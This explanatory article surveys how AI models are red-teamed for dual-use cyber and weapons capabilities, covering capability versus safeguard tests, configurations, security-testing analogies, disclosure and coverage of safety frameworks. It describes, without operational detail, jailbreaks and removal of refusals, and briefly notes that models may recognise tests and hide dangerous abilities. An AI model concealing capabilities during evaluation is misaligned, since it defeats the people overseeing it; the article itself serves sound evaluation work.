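# Adversarial testing of AI models for dual-use capabilities: coverage and reliability

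## What this testing is and what it tries to find out

Adversarial testing of an AI model means deliberately trying to make the model do what it should not, or to show what it could do for an attacker. Most of the field calls this red-teaming, and both people and automated programs do it. Developers, government institutes and outside specialists test general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, before release. When the worry is serious harm, testers mostly check whether a model will help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nearly all AI companies' published safety policies set their alarm thresholds in those areas, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University.

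These are areas of dual-use capability, meaning abilities that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a company fix them or help an intruder break in. Knowledge of virology is useful for vaccine research and could also be useful for a weapons project. Zhang points out that the skills that make leading models valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous in the wrong hands, so a developer that removed them would lose much of what it sells. Developers usually keep the ability and add safeguards against misuse. They train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and place others around it, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and checks on who holds an account.

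### What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

People often confuse capability tests with safeguard tests. A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it, while a safeguard test measures whether those safeguards stop a determined user from getting harmful help.

Capability tests and safeguard tests differ in timing and method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, places capability tests after a developer has trained the model to follow instructions and before it adds guardrails, because the model usually performs best then. Testers may use any means they have, including further training, careful wording and extra software, to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Safeguard tests come once the guardrails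 are in place, and testers rely mainly on the wording of their requests. They need to repeat these tests whenever the developer changes the guardrails, trains the model further or gives it a new tool. A developer uses the capability results to decide how strong the guardrails must be, and the safeguard results to decide whether they are strong enough for release.

When the public version of a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have answered. Whether it could have answered matters as soon as someone finds a way past the refusal. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away and run the model with no outside filter. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, even when it is reported under that heading. Conversely, if a version with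 no safeguards produces dangerous help, that does not establish that a member of the public could get the same help from the finished product.

Developers frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2025 that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Its report, which drew on a workshop of academics, officials and company staff, suggests including a version of the model without guardrails whenever the aim is to test the guardrails.

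If the unguarded model completes a harmful task and the guarded one does not, the safeguards are having some effect, at least against the testers' attempts. If neither completes it, the guarded model's failure is no evidence that the safeguards work, because the model also failed without them. Testing only the guarded model cannot distinguish these cases.

### Four forms of test

Zhang lists three main methods: automated assessments, probing by experts, and trials with human participants. Tasks a model does with tools usually count as automated assessments, but they can go wrong in their own ways, so they get a separate paragraph here.

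A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, usually automated, so testers can compare current models with each other and with earlier ones. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with one of its own leading closed models on practical biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. By Zhang's account, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, and the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Benchmarks can also test safeguards if testers count refusals. However, a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top, and scores come out too high if the questions have leaked into the training data. Good written answers also don't show that a person could succeed at the laboratory work.

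In open-ended probing, experts question the model and choose each next step based on its last reply. A virologist can notice that an answer is nearly right and press on the missing part, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Probing is therefore better at finding problems that nobody had thought to write a question about, but it is much harder to repeat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, note that results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A large number of attacks is also little evidence of broad coverage. An early Anthropic exercise produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, observe that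 some of the testers, working under time pressure, kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there.

Agent tasks measure what a model gets done. An AI agent is a model set up to act over many steps with little supervision, using tools that let it run code, create files or use the web. The tester gives it a goal inside a closed practice environment and checks whether it achieves it. In computer security the standard exercise is capture the flag, in which the agent has to find a piece of hidden text on a practice system with deliberate weaknesses. Scoring is clear because the agent either finds the text or does not. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum separates tests of whether a model knows how to carry out a step from tests of whether it can carry out the step independently. The main weakness of agent tasks is that results depend on the scaffolding, the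 additional software that gives the model its tools and helps it through the task. With poor scaffolding, a capable model can fail and get the same score as a model that lacks the ability.

The fourth form tests people by giving one group the model and another only ordinary resources such as web search, then comparing how well they do the same task. The improvement with the model is called uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should focus on uplift because harm depends on what users become able to do beyond what conventional tools already allow. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab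 work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Benchmarks can't provide such direct evidence of uplift. But the ratio alone doesn't show how many people succeeded, since a fivefold rise could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and someone who can write a workable plan may not be able to carry it out. The result also depends on the choice of comparison group, and Zhang notes that researchers often have trouble agreeing on a baseline.

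### How a configuration changes the meaning of a result

Whatever form the testing takes, testers examine a configuration, meaning an exact combination of model version, safeguards, tools and settings, rather than the model in general.

Arithmetic is a harmless example. Bengio and colleagues mention a calculator app as an addition that improves a model's mathematics. Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply two forty-digit numbers and it gets the answer wrong. The tester connects a calculator, changes nothing else, and the model gets the answer right. A school then uses the same model and calculator as a homework tutor, with an instruction never to give final answers. A pupil enters the same problem and the model refuses to answer it. A report based on just one of these sessions could accurately say that the model can't solve the problem, that it can, or that it won't.

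The same problem arises when the task is dangerous instead of a sum. Testing the model without tools would understate what it can do for an attacker who has them. Testing only the tutor would measure the tutor's restrictions, which the tester might report as a lack of ability. Attackers choose their own configuration, so a result needs to be reported with the configuration used to get it. Readers should look for this in the model report, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing (many developers call it a system card or model card). The configuration should also suit the threat model, a stated account of who might misuse the model, with what skills and resources, and to do what. A test without tools may be fair if the threat model is a casual user with a free chatbot account, but it would be a poor one for a well-funded group with its own programmers.

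### Why one failure outweighs many clean results

If a tester gets dangerous help out of a model and someone competent confirms that the help is real, that one example is enough to show that the failure is possible. How often it would happen and how much harm would follow remain open questions.

A clean result, in which a test found no dangerous capability or safeguard failure, shows much less. There may have been nothing to find, or the testers may have had too little time, tested the wrong version of the model, or not found the wording that would have worked. How much weight the result deserves depends on coverage, the share of the relevant threats, configurations and ways of asking that the test examined, and on how hard the testers tried within that share. CSET treats red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding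 no risks does not mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape notice, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. They add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might stay hidden during testing.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger made the point more starkly to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. Zhang quotes him as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous and "cannot show that it is safe". He is right that tests cannot prove safety, but clean results still have some value. If capable people with full access search for weeks and find nothing, the system is at least unlikely to have failures that are easy to find. A clean result from two days of work by generalists on the public version would be very weak evidence of safety.

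Past results are a reason to be especially careful with safeguard tests that find no bypass. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* covers two years of testing up to late 2025. Safeguards improved over that time, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. If skilled testers with enough time have always found a bypass, a team that reports none is more likely to have stopped early than to have tested the first system without one.

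Developers face the same asymmetry when they decide whether to release a model. In 2025, several companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had demonstrated that they would. By February 2026, Zhang recounts, Anthropic was reporting that it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive evaluation, that its Claude Opus 4.6 might assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and that it might soon be unable to get a clear answer at the next threshold.

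### From war games to routine practice

The practice of appointing someone to play the enemy is centuries old, with roots in warfare and religion. Feffer and colleagues trace the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists then adopted the term for people who imitate an attacker's methods against a network. This work is closely related to penetration testing, in which experts try to find weaknesses in a computer system. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security.

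The term "red-teaming" took on a looser meaning as it moved into AI. Feffer and colleagues compared six early AI red-teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some looked for specific risks, such as those to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The organisers of only three exercises published specific examples of what they had found. The researchers thought red-teaming was useful as a broad category, but wrote that presenting it as the cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

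On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave red-teaming an official US definition. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order also counted a model as dual-use even if it was provided to users with safeguards, which gave legal form to the distinction between capability and safeguards. Critics found the definition of red-teaming too broad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* points out that it reached well beyond security and did not strictly require adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues complained that it did not specify who should take part or what should happen to the findings. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). By then the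 phrase had spread, and the Frontier Model Forum had used it in its own taxonomy.

The testing continued without the order. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has tested over 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In June 2026 President Trump signed his own order, which focuses on cyber capabilities. It invites companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

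This testing is routine, but how it is done is not settled. The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order in which governments test is also in dispute. Later in September, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute could test them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

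## Rules taken from security testing, and where they stop fitting

Computer security had a settled routine for penetration testing long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In a penetration test, an organisation pays specialists to break into its systems so that it can fix the weak points before a real intruder finds them. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published as NIST Special Publication 800-115, sets out the procedure for US federal agencies. The software tools it lists are long out of date, but the order of work has changed little. AI testers have adopted parts of this routine, and some parts suit a model much better than others.

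### Agreements before the test

Suppose a hospital hires an outside firm to attack its network. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the firm first needs written permission. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in every intrusive test. The lawyers can limit liability for damage and have the testers sign nondisclosure agreements. If another company hosts some of the hospital's systems, that company usually must also consent in writing.

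Government institutes that test AI models also work under signed agreements, as CAISI does with several developers. Someone who tests a public chatbot uninvited often has less protection. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Safe harbour promises are meant to provide that protection. The rule about outside consent suits AI agents particularly well, because an agent with web access can reach computers whose owners never agreed to a test.

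The hospital and the firm next write down what the testers may attack. They list systems by network address and preferably by name, and add an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database too important to risk. A hospital would probably exclude the monitors in intensive care.

The hospital can draw up a fairly complete list of its machines because somebody installed each one, and the testers can scan the network for any it has forgotten. No such list exists for a model's abilities, because developers don't install them one at a time. They train the model and then find out what it can do, and Sinha and colleagues note that models routinely succeed and fail in ways people didn't predict. The scope of an AI test is therefore a list of things somebody thought to try. A security firm can report that it tested 180 of 200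 servers, but an AI tester can't report a similar fraction because the total is unknown. CSET suggests shrinking the problem by closely restricting what a model may do instead of listing what it may not do. That could work for an assistant that only books appointments, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose model.

Before an intrusive test, the two sides often also sign rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may do, which targets they may test and at what times, and when they must stop. Scarfone and colleagues explain that this document authorises acts that the organisation's own policies would normally forbid. Their template covers the names of the testers, their hours and tools, the handling of data, whom to call in an emergency, the conditions that halt the test, and the procedure for restarting it. If the testers find a real intruder, for instance,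 they should stop work on the affected systems while the hospital responds. The head of the test team and the hospital's senior management sign the document.

Nearly all of this would suit AI testing with little change, and Sinha and colleagues urge AI red teams to adopt it. Deciding how far to go is harder. A penetration tester can stop just before the action that would cause damage. For example, a tester who has gained full control of a monitor has good evidence that an intruder could switch it off, and doesn't need to do so. But a model that answers the first half of a dangerous question correctly might still get the second half wrong. If testers stop halfway, they don't know whether the model has the ability, and if they continue, they may produce the hazardous text they wanted to avoid. The rules of engagement should set out in advance how far testers will go and which specialist they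 will consult.

### Information, time and records

Security testers classify tests by how much the tester knows about the target. In the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, white-box testers examine a program's source code, black-box testers have only the finished program, and grey-box testing combines the two. White-box testing is usually the cheaper way to find flaws in an organisation's own software, but black-box testing can catch faults between components that reading the code would miss. Many people also use the terms more loosely to describe how much testers know about the organisation they are attacking.

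AI testers have borrowed these words. A black-box tester types requests into the public product, while a white-box tester also has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Nobody can yet find a model's dangerous abilities by reading its weights, the way a programmer can notice a missing check by reading source code. Sinha and colleagues point out that most understanding of models still comes from comparing what goes in with what comes out. Weights are still very useful because a tester can train the model further or remove its refusals, but these are ways to run better experiments, not to replace them with inspection. A reader who sees "white-box" in a model report should look for what the testers had and what they did with it.

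The problem of time limits in security testing applies fully to AI. Scarfone and colleagues complain that organisations often add security tests late, with little notice and little time, while real attackers take as long as they like. AI testers may likewise have a fixed period before release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model remains available.

During a penetration test, each tester logs the date and time, the source and target machines, the tool and the command. The client can use the log to tell the test from a real attack, and the testers can use it to defend themselves if someone blames them for a crash. AI testers can easily save every exchange with a model, and they should save the exact configuration too. But even a perfect log doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the result. Many software flaws behave the same way every time, though some depend on timing.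 Model output is usually partly random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on another. Testers should therefore record the number of attempts as well as the successes. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised testing under varied conditions for the same reason.

Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to encrypt the log and findings, restrict access to them, and destroy them properly when nobody needs them, because they would show an intruder the organisation's weak points. Once the hospital has repaired those weak points, the records are mostly useless to an intruder. An AI transcript containing workable instructions for a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after the developer had fixed the model, because a reader could follow the instructions without the model. AI testers can borrow the storage rules from security testing, but they can't assume that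 fixing the model makes the records safe.

### Severity, repair and retesting

At the end of a penetration test, the testers report the weaknesses they found, rate the risk and recommend repairs. If they find something critical, such as a way to gain administrator rights on an essential system, they report it immediately. For known flaws, Scarfone and colleagues refer testers to a public NIST database that uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A shared score is useful because the same flaw in the same program has broadly similar effects wherever the program runs, although each organisation must still consider how much it depends on the affected machine.

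The severity of a model's answer depends much more on what the user could do next. In CSET's example, an attacker uses a language model to help break into a network. How much the model helps depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network itself. A test of the model alone might capture the first two but can't capture the third. The same output might contain nothing new for an expert and be useless to a beginner, yet help someone with moderate training past an obstacle.

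AI researchers often report an attack success rate instead, meaning the share of attempts in which the model gave a forbidden answer. This rate measures how often the safeguards failed, but not how much the failures matter. A 60% success rate at getting facts from a school textbook is less worrying than a 1% success rate at getting expert help with a weapon. Sinha and colleagues report that research on jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model break its safety policies, has been criticized for overlooking whether a web search would have produced the same material. They advise red teams to consult chemists or virologists when the risk is weapons development.

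The security routine fits AI models worst at the repair stage. After a penetration test, Scarfone and colleagues want the organisation to look for the cause of each flaw, try the repair on a test system, apply it and check that it worked. The hospital might find that a server is out of date because nobody is responsible for updates. Many software flaws need only a small change to the code, but a model has no faulty line to correct. The developer instead trains it further or adds a filter, which may also change its answers to harmless requests. Some weaknesses have no known fix. According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers have studied altered images that fool image-recognition systems for over a decade and made little progress on preventing the errors.

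Sinha and colleagues also point out that some weaknesses in conventional computer systems can't be eliminated either. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add layers of defence. The paper proposes recording AI weaknesses as security catalogues do, with one entry for the general class and others for each specific instance. This would help readers of a model report tell whether "we fixed the problem" means that the developer blocked one wording or dealt with everything similar.

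Scarfone and colleagues say that a retest can confirm a repair only if it is a "mirror copy" of the original test. For a model, an exact copy is necessary but far from sufficient. Suppose a harmful request succeeds once in every fifty attempts. A repair that does nothing has a 98% chance of appearing to work if a tester repeats the request once, and still a 36% chance if the tester repeats it fifty times independently. A useful retest would repeat the original request many times, try it in other words and check whether the repair had weakened anything else. CSET suggests also measuring how much testers have to change a successful request to get past a new version's guardrails. This would give some idea of whether the repair made the attack harder, although a small change in wording can take a long time to find.

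### Threat-led tests of banks

A penetration test can be unrealistic because people know it is coming. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test and loosen them again afterwards. An AI developer could similarly submit a stricter configuration for testing than the one it releases.

European bank regulators avoid this by keeping the test secret from the bank's own defenders. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed the scheme, TIBER-EU, and published it in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) states that EU law now requires selected financial firms to undergo this kind of test at least every three years.

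The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the procedure. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, and an official from the supervising authority oversees it. An outside firm investigates who is likely to attack this particular bank and how. Red team testers, usually also from outside the bank, then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. The bank chooses which critical functions to include, normally no more than ten, and explains in writing why it left any out. The scenarios must cover at least a service interruption, data tampering and a leak of confidential information.

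Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. Because criminals may have months to prepare and fewer scruples, the control team can give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, but must log it. The testers then have four weeks to write a report that covers failed attacks and leg-ups as well as successes. The defenders write their own account, and the two groups go through the attack together step by step. The tests have no pass or fail, and the ECB calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The authority signs a statement that the test followed the rules, and the statement must list any in-scope functions that nobody tested.

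The leg-up has a close equivalent in AI testing. When a developer gives testers a model without refusals, as some do for CAISI, it saves them the time a patient attacker would spend getting past those refusals. Readers should expect the same record that a bank must keep, showing what help the testers received and when. Copying the list of untested functions would be even more valuable, because readers of a clean result would otherwise have to guess what the testers left out. Developers that monitor accounts for misuse could also keep a test secret from their monitoring staff to see whether they notice it.

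The research on likely attackers is harder to copy. Criminals attack banks often enough to leave plenty of evidence about their methods. Anyone writing a threat model for AI-assisted biological weapons has far fewer cases to draw on and must rely more on expert judgement. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for speculating about threats without basing them on real intelligence, though they accept that speculative scenarios can help researchers find new kinds of attack.

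A bank that chooses an easy test leaves itself and its customers exposed, but if an AI developer does the same, much of the harm could fall on people who have never used its product. This seems a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the test's scope, as the authority does in TIBER-EU.

### Coordinated disclosure

People also find security flaws outside organised tests. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the owner privately and waits before publishing the flaw, so that the owner has time to repair it. This gives the owner a head start on attackers, and the prospect of publication discourages it from ignoring the problem. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the owner publish a policy in advance, allow publication after a grace period and keep the finder informed about progress. If the same flaw affects several companies, someone must be responsible for telling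 all of them.

The AI field has only partly adopted this. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers who attack AI models often skip the standard disclosure steps, and that developers don't always learn from one another's problems. In one case, researchers found a way to make an OpenAI model reveal its training data and told the company, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.

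Some rules from security testing would fit AI models poorly even if everyone cooperated. A publication deadline makes sense if the owner can finish the repair by then. If there is no complete repair, users are still exposed at the deadline, so Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines and wider consultation, especially for models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model can release a corrected version but can't recall the old copies. Details of a software flaw also become much less useful to attackers as owners install the fix, but details of a dangerous biological method would not, so a finder may have to withhold some of them permanently.

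### The comparison between AI and cyber red teams

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, and sort the papers by the testing stages each one mentioned. None of the AI papers reported pre-test agreements, scanning, vulnerability analysis or attacks on conventional software. All of the AI papers, but none of the cyber papers, reported an attack on an AI component.

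*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a "critical disconnect" between current AI red-teaming practice and what the security field already knows. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, places AI red-teaming within software testing methods that are more than four decades old and warns against reinventing them. CSET observes that most AI red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation from the product around it. One exception is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), in which a Microsoft team describes imitating real attacks on complete systems.

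The counts are less damning than they look because they cover only what people wrote about, which isn't everything they did. An academic with a new attack method has no client, so there is no contract to report. Company teams do have something like clients, but CSET notes that companies share little about how they test. The review is therefore good evidence that published research neglects the early stages, but much weaker evidence that working AI red teams skip them.

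A more basic objection is that AI systems differ in kind from conventional software. People who hold this view want separate centres for disclosing AI weaknesses and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that practices from security testing would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software. They add that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, which a test of the model alone would miss.

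Their reply is convincing for safeguard tests, because filters, account checks and an agent's tools are all software, and someone who can get round the account checks may not need to jailbreak the model. It is less convincing for capability tests, in which a cooperative developer hands over a model and the testers measure how much biology it can do. There is no network to scan and nothing to break into, so leaving out those stages is not a flaw. The testers still need to agree beforehand on the purpose, the limits and when to stop, and the security specialists' criticism on that point applies to both kinds of test.

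## Setting the scope and recording what it leaves out

Testers cannot check a general-purpose model for every possible harm, so they have to choose which dangers to look for. A clean result applies only to those dangers. A careful scope therefore includes a record of what the testers decided to leave out.

### Building a threat model

Setting the scope starts with a threat model. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to try to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it might provide personnel files instead. If a team with lockpicks fails, the bank learns something about its locks but very little about whether its employees could be persuaded to open the vault.

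The designer of a test for an AI model has to work back from a harm to something testable. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to break into companies and demand ransoms. The developer might imagine a gang of four with one competent programmer, a few thousand dollars and a subscription to the public chatbot. It then divides the crime into steps and looks for the ones this gang couldn't manage without the model. It tests those steps, because the model's help changes little where the gang can already buy what it needs cheaply.

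The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, convenes evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US to compare their methods for biology evaluations. The group's plan, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, applies the same reasoning. To infer that a model has changed the risk, evaluators need to specify the attacker, the setting in which people use the model and the pathway to harm. They also need evidence that the ability they measured would remove a bottleneck on that pathway or make the harm more severe. Evidence that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed may mean more than a higher score on a knowledge test, which may mean little if attackers still lack materials or hands-on skill.

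NTI also distinguishes AI that lowers barriers for people with less expertise from AI that extends what capable people can do. These need different tests because a novice may need patient explanation of things any specialist knows, while a specialist may want help with one hard problem and find those explanations useless. If the scope refers only to "malicious users", testers won't know which kind of help to look for.

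The designer must also decide what result would cross a threshold. For the ransom gang, the threshold might be completing the missing step in at least three of ten attempts on a practice network. Before the test, someone should write down why the number is three, because afterwards people who want to release the model can easily find reasons why four out of ten isn't alarming.

Testers can also adopt a threat model without noticing, because test software comes with one built in. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and found that the ones built around a ready-made set of prompts were convenient but not very flexible. For example, a tool might check whether an outsider can trick an office assistant into emailing confidential data. The company wouldn't learn from that test whether the same assistant might wreck its systems with no attacker involved.

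### Thresholds in published safety frameworks

Many large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they plan to identify and control severe risks. These are the natural place to look for thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

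Some companies define a threshold by the size of a disaster. OpenAI's "High" level is for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold was much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

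A tester can't measure any of these directly. The tester needs an ability that a test can measure, and a reason to think that the ability could lead to the disaster. Meta came closer than most to providing both. One of its scenarios is the fully automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. Meta says that the ability to reliably solve complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level would make this possible. A security tester could design a test from that description.

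Stelling and colleagues found little published reasoning of this kind. Only Meta and xAI described concrete threat scenarios or the chain of causes leading to harm, and no company published scores for how likely or severe its scenarios were. Most companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. They tended to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. If 5% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 9% complete it with the model, people could reasonably disagree about whether that uplift is meaningful. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

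Bengio and colleagues report that Magic, a smaller developer, uses scores on capability benchmarks as its thresholds. Outsiders can easily check a benchmark score, but someone still has to explain why the danger begins at that score and not ten points higher.

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues has limits. They scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, so a company with detailed private threat models could score badly. It might have a good reason to keep its biology threat models private, since a precise account of where attackers get stuck could help them. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had assessed. Still, readers cannot check whether a threshold is justified if the reasoning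 behind it is private.

The companies also justified their frameworks' exclusions poorly. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they had excluded others. Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks because it considered the research on their likelihood too immature. But immature research leaves the size of those risks uncertain, which is no reason to think they are small. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

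Another difficulty is that some thresholds depend on what other developers have already released. In November 2026 the company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, and rated its biological weapons risk "Limited". Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines "Limited" as no material change in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and above the reference score of 31% for human experts. But four of the other models also scored at least 60%, so by this definition Beam added little.

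This reasoning makes some sense, because withholding Beam would hardly hinder an attacker who can download a similar model. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, even if all their models have become dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Readers should therefore check whether a threshold is absolute or relative, and which models the developer used for comparison.

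### A coverage grid

Testers can turn a set of threat models into a grid and mark which cells they tested. For example, a developer might be concerned about four domains: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, and computer security. It might divide misuse in each domain into five stages and consider three levels of user skill (novice, trained and expert). It might also test four configurations: the public chatbot, the chatbot with web search, an agent with more tools, and a version without safeguards. The grid would then have 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells.

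A campaign that tests 36 of these cells covers 15% of the grid, but the developer can still truthfully write that it tested all four domains.

| Domain | Cells tested in campaign A | Cells tested in campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Chemistry | 9 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 9 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Computer security | 9 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Total | 36 of 240 | 36 of 240 |

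In campaign A, the testers tried stages 1 to 3 at every level of skill, but only on the public chatbot. They never tested an agent or a version without safeguards, or reached the last two stages in any domain. In campaign B, they examined more than half of the computer security cells and almost nothing else, so a clean result would be useful evidence about the risk of cyberattacks but very little evidence about chemical weapons.

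The map is more informative than the percentage, which depends on how finely the designer divides the grid. If the same developer added ten languages as a further dimension, the grid would have 2,400 cells, and the same 36 tests would cover 1.5% of them. Two developers' percentages therefore can't be compared unless they used the same grid. The grid also contains only dangers that somebody thought of.

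Some cells are also more important than others. If an expert with every available tool and a version without safeguards can't get the model to complete a stage, the public chatbot probably can't complete it either, so one well-chosen test gives some evidence about several neighbouring cells. A campaign that covers 15% of the grid by testing the most powerful configurations may be better than one that covers 40% by testing the weakest. This reasoning works for what the model can do, but less well for uplift, because a novice might benefit from an explanation that an expert would ignore. It doesn't work for safeguards, which differ between configurations.

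Testers also need a rule for when to mark a cell as tested. One multiple-choice question shouldn't be enough. NTI points out that a low score helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers adequately elicited the system's performance. Testers need to record more about the configuration than the product name, because setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score. Evaluators don't always report this setting.

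The record should include a reason for each blank cell. The testers may have lacked time, legal permission or a suitable specialist, or they may have judged the combination irrelevant. Removing irrelevant cells is reasonable but easy to abuse. If the developer in the example removed 60 untested cells as implausible, its coverage would rise from 15% to 20% without any more testing. The developer should therefore justify each removal in writing, as a bank must under TIBER-EU.

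### Why hours are a weak measure

Developers often describe the size of a campaign in hours. Reflection reports 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming with Handshake and 500 hours with Mercor, covering 13 categories of harm. Four were biological, chemical, radiological/nuclear and cyber; the others included copyright, privacy, self-harm and sexual content.

Reflection doesn't break the hours down by category. An equal split would give each category about 115 hours, or just under three working weeks for one person, but biology might have received 400 hours or ten. The hours were also spread across several versions of the model. Testers worked throughout development, partly on variants of a separate safety-trained model that Reflection later used to train Beam. The company used the failures they found to improve its training. That is a sensible way to build a safer model, but only some of the 1,500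 hours were spent on the version that people can download.

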